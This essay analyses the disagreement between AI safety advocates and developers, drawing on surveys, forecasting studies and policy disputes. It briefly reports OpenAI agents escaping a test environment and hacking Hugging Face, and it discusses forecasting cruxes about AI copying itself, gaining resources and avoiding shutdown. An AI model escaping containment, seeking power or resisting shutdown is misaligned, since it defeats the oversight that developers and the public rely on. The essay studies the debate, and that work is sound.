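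Other critics think people who worry about AI are sincere but foolish. According to Scripps News, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin told CNN that making a machine spring to life is such a profound experience that it's easy to see why AI people have been "seduced" into predicting limitless progress. Yann LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Listeners who think a speaker is sincere but deluded may still see no point in hearing the argument.

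### Love, hate and a $12 bonus

Psychologists have measured a similar habit in political and armed conflicts. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people how much a side acted out of love for its own group and how much out of hatred for the other. Americans rated the motives of either their own political party or the opposing one. Israelis and Palestinians rated the motives behind both sides' support for attacks across the Gaza border.

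| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group thought its own side acted more from love and the other side more from hate, although the Palestinians rated love and hate almost equally as motives for their own side. These answers don't reveal anyone's true motives, because people may flatter their own side as well as misjudge their opponents.

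In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who blamed Palestinian violence more on hatred were less willing to negotiate, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Waytz and colleagues asked some of them to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks, or how one cares for family and feels grief, but neither exercise changed the motives they attributed to Palestinians.

A cash prize for accuracy changed people's answers in the last study, in which 331 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties. Some of them learned that whoever guessed the other party's answers most accurately would get $12. People without that offer rated their opponents' hate at 5.27 and love at 3.89, while those with it rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. Across both parties, people rated their own side's love at 4.66 and its hate at 4.09, so the offer brought guesses much closer to how partisans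 saw themselves. It also made people slightly more optimistic about reaching an agreement, but not measurably more willing to negotiate.

Waytz and colleagues think the bonus made people pay closer attention and care more about being right. But it may also have changed what people were trying to guess. The instructions said the researchers would compare each guess with the motives opponents had reported, so someone could try to win the bonus by predicting that opponents would describe themselves kindly, without believing that description. Even so, the result suggests that people can predict how their opponents see themselves when they have a reason to try.

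*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found the same basic pattern in two more samples of American partisans, of 635 and 641 people. Those who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but no better of their own party's. If the AI dispute is similar, suspicion should be strongest among advocates who think developers may get everyone killed and developers who think advocates may destroy their work. The parallel is loose, because the two sides usually accuse each other of greed rather than hatred.

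### Warnings as marketing or a bid for regulation

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, is a leading proponent of the view that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. In May 2025 he said that mass job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them beyond the evidence and "there is an agenda here", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By October he was accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has also called its safety alerts a "sales pitch", The Daily Wire reports.

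The marketing charge is that a company calls its product dangerous to advertise how powerful it is. The goal of regulatory capture is different. Established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. For example, safety tests that cost $20 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $2 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. But he thinks telling people that AI could kill everyone is the worst marketing campaign imaginable, so he doesn't see the warnings as clever marketing.

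The best evidence that Anthropic's lobbying serves its own interests is a draft federal bill that it showed to lawmakers in 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would also override certain state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that Anthropic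 spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

However, the proposal does not look like a plot against start-ups. The framework behind the bill covers only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Sacks still objected that a lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports.

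Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill to regulate AI was too weak. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argued that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might not trust a president with emergency power over a company the president dislikes. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then promised to revise parts of the draft, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

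Critics can read strict rules as an attack on Anthropic's rivals and lenient rules as protection for Anthropic. If critics treat both readings as proof of the company's self-interest, no bill could disprove it.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, disputed the claim that the warnings are marketing, arguing that they hurt the companies commercially. Politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," Kantrowitz wrote. He conceded that whistleblowers may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups from speaking out, but added that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

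The commercial damage may have been smaller than Kantrowitz expected. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company went public later that autumn at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the warnings. A reputation for caution can also help a company hire. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts top researchers and is good marketing because it's sincere.

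### The testimonies on frominside.ai

In September 2026, lab researchers responded to the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing, in filmed interviews that Palisade Research published on frominside.ai. They said that their fears about existential risk were sincere, and that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, SMARTmania reports. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

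People in a marketing campaign would also claim to be sincere. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she said, because the lab pays her.

The sacrifices employees make in order to speak are better evidence. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi points out that labs discourage current staff from discussing these fears, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried often feel they have to resign before speaking. A company that wanted its staff to spread fear would have no reason to discourage them. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

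Cases like this are good evidence that individual employees mean what they say. They are weaker evidence about employers' motives, because a company's lobbyists can make use of an engineer's honest fear.

### Salaries and scepticism

Some safety advocates say that developers dismiss the danger because their income depends on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this argument on Twitter, borrowing the novelist Upton Sinclair's point that a salary can prevent a man from understanding something. Habryka thought it was very hard to convince people that their own job does more harm than good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related accusation in a speech quoted in *On the Psychology of AI People* (Romero, 2025), saying that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

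A great deal of money depends on whether people think AI is dangerous. An engineer with shares in an AI company would probably lose money in a slowdown, and people find it easier to believe what they want to be true. Hiring could also make a company's staff more sceptical of the danger without changing anyone's mind, because people who think AI will kill everyone are less likely to apply for jobs building it.

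But if income were the main cause of scepticism, people in industry should be far less worried than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the UCL survey, about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff are generally more concerned is also evidence against the income explanation, since they probably have the most money at stake. The comparisons with academics are imperfect because academics may have industry funding or hope for a job at a lab.

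Some sceptics have no obvious reason to protect the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be specific enough to prove or disprove, and pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet.

Another safety advocate told Habryka that salaries were only a small part of the explanation. Many AI researchers have other good job options, and they could discuss the danger much more without coming close to resigning. The advocate thought that many hadn't heard the arguments in detail, and that those who changed their minds kept quiet for fear of sounding weird.

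The charge can also apply to safety advocates. Many people at safety nonprofits would need new jobs if everyone agreed that AI was safe.

### Testing whether a claim is sincere

An observation can help to separate sincere speakers from strategic ones only if they would tend to behave differently.

| Observation | Why it suggests sincerity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The claim costs the speaker something | Strategic speakers try to avoid losses | The speaker may expect a bigger gain later |
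| The speaker held the view before having a commercial interest in it | The interest can't have caused the view | The interest may now keep the speaker from changing it |
| The speaker says the same thing in private | A strategic speaker can drop the act in private | People who report private remarks may be unusual |
| The speaker supports rules that bind their own employer | Strategic speakers prefer rules for other people | The rules may hurt competitors more |

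Anthropic appears fairly willing to risk harm to its business for its stance on AI safety. In its October 2026 IPO filing, it told investors that this stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Axios reported that the company had no plans to change its behaviour, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the risk was less remote than many that companies list in such filings.

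Amodei's interest in safety also predates Anthropic. He co-wrote a well-known paper on the subject in 2016, about five years before the company existed, although the paper dealt with accidents rather than extinction.

Private and public statements also broadly agree. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though it would presumably rather reassure them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, employees should be less worried in private than their companies claim to be in public.

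Anthropic's record on binding rules is mixed. Its bill would require the company to test its models, publish reports and submit to outside evaluators, but it would also let labs pay those evaluators and would limit the government's power to stop a model. Most likely, people at Anthropic believe their warnings, and its policy team also protects the company's interests.

The same tests reveal much less about LeCun. He spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and now has his own company, AMI Labs, which works on "world models", AI for the physical world that he expects to overtake language models. His view that AI poses no threat to humanity has suited both companies, and a start-up also benefits from light regulation. He was already at Meta when he became known as a sceptic in the AI risk debate, so his statements from that time can't show that the view came before the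 commercial interest.

LeCun kept his view after leaving Meta, which is slight evidence that he is sincere, but he soon had a new company to protect. He has also warned that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Saying this while raising $1 billion for an AI company could hurt his fundraising, but it could also help him persuade investors to back an alternative to those labs.

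None of this is evidence that LeCun is insincere. Sceptics have fewer ways to prove their sincerity, because someone who fears AI can resign in protest, while a sincere sceptic and a greedy one would both stay in the job. Worried people will therefore tend to pass these tests more often, even if both sides are equally honest. LeCun could offer some proof of his sincerity by supporting a rule that would cost AMI Labs money.

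### When motives matter

People can sincerely believe a claim that benefits them, and neither the belief nor the benefit shows whether the claim is true. A dentist who earns money from fillings may honestly believe that a patient needs one, but the tooth could still be healthy. The dentist's motives matter most when the patient has to take the diagnosis on trust, and less when a second dentist can check it against an X-ray.

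Listeners largely have to trust estimates of the chance of extinction, such as Evan Hubinger's, and Kantrowitz calls such numbers guesswork. But people can check many of the claims behind them. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blames badly designed containment and says such incidents are entirely preventable, and security engineers can assess whether he is right.

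Biosecurity specialists could also test the arguments in the dispute over biological weapons without knowing who pays either side. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. He thinks an AI system would face similar obstacles to making biological weapons. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter AI could trick a person into building and releasing a virus.

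## What disagreement remains after the two sides talk

If AI safety advocates and AI developers disagree mostly because they misunderstand each other, a long and well-informed conversation should bring them closer. If they still disagree when each side can describe the other's position correctly, they disagree about the issue itself.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough test of this kind on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published it the following year. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster 0.38%, and neither group had persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered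 the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and argued well for that estimate. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project.

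The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened when discussions on the project's forum became combative.

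Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

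The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all of the change came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics: GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than the three had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

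### What the small movement rules out

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute. The groups might not understand each other, expect different things to happen by 2030, expect different things after that, or see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

Misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everybody would be very hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless. The concerned group still ended up at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

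That is good evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry if somebody explained the danger to them properly. It isn't conclusive, because a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But if 80 hours isn't enough to persuade sceptics, a newspaper article or conference talk probably won't be either.

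The wider dispute may still include false disagreement, because the project measured how far apart two small groups were, not how far apart people think the two sides are. A developer who believes that every safety advocate expects doom is still mistaken, however firmly these 22 people held their views.

The results also depend heavily on who took part. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so a typical AI researcher, who puts the risk at 5% to 10%, would probably not have qualified for either group. The sceptics had already spent months on the question in the tournament without changing their minds, which suggests that the most persuadable people had left the pool before the project began. But the institute also looked for people who would cooperate, so a random pair of opponents might have done worse. Most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters who don't build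 AI, so the results apply less to developers than to people who forecast as a hobby or for a living.

Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. Asked whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The paper reports that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The sample didn't include scholars who gave up partway, so even these figures may make the method look more effective than it is.

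### The search for cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would either happen or not by 2030. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of existential risk would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the estimate if it didn't happen, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must be the average of the two:

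*current risk = chance of event × risk if it happens + chance of no event × risk if it doesn't*

This rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average.

The table gives median answers to some of the most informative questions. The median concerned participant started at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

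| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
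| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI is found to have swayed a democratic election on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find self-copying abilities in AI. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30 points apart. If evaluators didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would be about 19 points. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic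 measure, the reduction is about 5%.

Even the best crux would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. It would narrow the gap mainly by reassuring the concerned group if several years passed without the feared abilities. The sceptics would become much more worried if the abilities appeared, but they thought that was unlikely.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would have given some weight to the superforecasters, but much less than to their own experts.

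The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk because of fast American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI models or a split between Democrats and Republicans over AI. These are popular topics, but settling arguments about them may not change either side's mind about the risk.

### Cruxes that later events have touched

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but events in 2025 and 2026 already bear on some of them.

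In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025 and has since proved new theorems. The concerned group had given AI a 10% chance of proving new theorems by 2030, and the sceptics had given it 20%. But both groups had expected such news to make them at most slightly more worried, so it probably hasn't resolved much of their disagreement.

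Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which fits that description. But the hack alone doesn't answer the question, because the developer would also have to try to disable or destroy the system.

**Self-copying AI.** The same hack makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI could evade control, but evaluators would still have to find that, outside a test, AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off. One sceptic had predicted that people would respond to such a finding by strengthening their safeguards. Later that July, more than 1,100 lab employees did ask for tools to pace AI development, though building those tools would be harder than asking for them.

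The five named alignment researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. In 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, and Soares was touring with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither seems to have halved his estimate. If neither has, the other three would all have to halve theirs by 2030 for the answer to be yes. A "no" would widen the gap, because it would make the median concerned participant more worried and not change the median sceptic's view.

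### Closer over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

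Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because they are medians.)

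Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The estimates were this close because the question counted milder disasters and covered a longer period. Counting milder disasters raised the sceptics' estimate for this century from about 0.1% to 7.6%, so the concerned group's estimate was about five times as high instead of over a hundred times. The gap for this century was still 27 percentage points. It narrowed over the longer period because the sceptics expected most of the risk to come after 2100.

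The sceptics expected a long delay partly because they thought AI would keep struggling with some important tasks, as self-driving cars have, and that robots would lag behind software. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or something else, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

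The word "sceptic" exaggerates the difference between the two sides. Some sceptics described themselves as worried about AI, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance. A safety advocate who assumes that low estimates mean indifference would misjudge both.

Forecasting Research Institute staff also traced part of the dispute to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theory. New facts about a particular AI system will seldom settle these differences.

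### Common ground between two famous forecasts

Two widely read works from April 2025 describe opposing futures for AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, like electricity or the internet.

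That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint article with writers from both sides. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the writers define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

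| Subject | What they agree on | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and life wouldn't be normal if it arrived within a decade | Whether it will arrive that soon |
| Economic effects | AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread is generally good | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
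| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them on its own | Whether people could hand over control later |
| Automated AI research | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause one or hit bottlenecks |

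They also agree that governments need more technical expertise, that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should check AI systems. These measures are more demanding than the modest precautions both sides accepted in 2015. But the list doesn't include a position on how fast companies should develop AI, which is the main policy dispute of 2026.

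The failed workshop is some of the best direct evidence of false disagreement. Well-informed opponents expected a large gap between their near-term forecasts, but they looked for it together and didn't find one. Similarly, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term progress in AI but still disagreed about extinction.

Both sides accept that strong AGI would transform the world if it came within ten years, but they disagree about how likely that is, so they can still disagree about what precautions to take. At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland thought strong AGI would more likely than not come by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

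According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the largest remaining difference is over self-improving AI. Its writers, from the *AI 2027* side, expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and think the resulting systems would overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology.

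Shared forecasts can also be wrong. The Asterisk writers all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI was already proving new theorems in 2026, so both sides seem to have underestimated its progress.

### Where the arguments part

Direct talks reach only a few people. For *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to compare arguments from people who may never have met. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and objected to four.

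The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value or a definition. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for the premises on which the arguments conflicted. If settling one contradiction would also resolve another, only the first counted as a root.

For existential risk, the researchers compared how often speakers used each type of premise with how often that type was a root of disagreement.

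| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists spent much of their time discussing present facts, but they seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that defensive AI can keep up with harmful AI, while Yampolskiy thinks AI will modify itself and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

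The comparison also gives a rough idea of how often opponents only seem to disagree. The models judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% of those on AI's effect on jobs, and 26% of those on its effect on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about AI companions could therefore often both be right.

One host chose all the guests, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. The guests also weren't answering each other, so a short conversation might have resolved some contradictions and revealed others. Still, the result is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's project, in which the two groups also differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of how AI would behave. Participants in that project expected that little of the evidence that could settle such differences would arrive by 2030.

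### An evening at Harvard

Conversation can also move people further from the average view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event where Soares presented a 13-minute case that AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

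Their average estimate of the risk if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 61% chose the same one both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
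| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less beforehand changed their minds more over the evening. This suggests that unfamiliarity matters for newcomers, even though it explained little among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried and none became more worried, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

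The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and started out far more worried than AI researchers. Some people may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares, who leads an organisation that campaigns on the danger, also co-wrote the paper. The survey measured persuasion by one side, so it can't show whether opponents would have moved closer together.

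### Telling people what others think

Another approach is to correct people's beliefs about each other's views without debating the arguments. The best comparison comes from climate change, where researchers know the true level of public support. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* describes an experiment with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. The underestimate ranged from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil.

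The researchers then told people the true level of agreement to see whether that would encourage climate action. This was largely ineffective. People seemed slightly more willing to express a pro-climate opinion, but the estimated effect was 0.05, with a 90% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no effect.

In Waytz and colleagues' study of American partisans, too, the $12 prize softened beliefs about opponents without measurably changing people's willingness to negotiate.

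Both results come from ordinary citizens, and AI experts could respond differently. Experts should be harder to persuade because they have thought more about their own views and have careers and friendships on one side of the dispute. But the adversarial collaboration gives one reason to expect a larger effect. Its participants said that few things would change their estimates as much as learning that people like themselves had changed theirs. A developer might therefore take the risk more seriously after learning that many other developers were worried, but learning that safety advocates were worried would probably have little effect.

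Even a slight rise in willingness to speak up could matter inside an AI company if one more person speaking up leads many others to do the same, as can happen in Granovetter's model.
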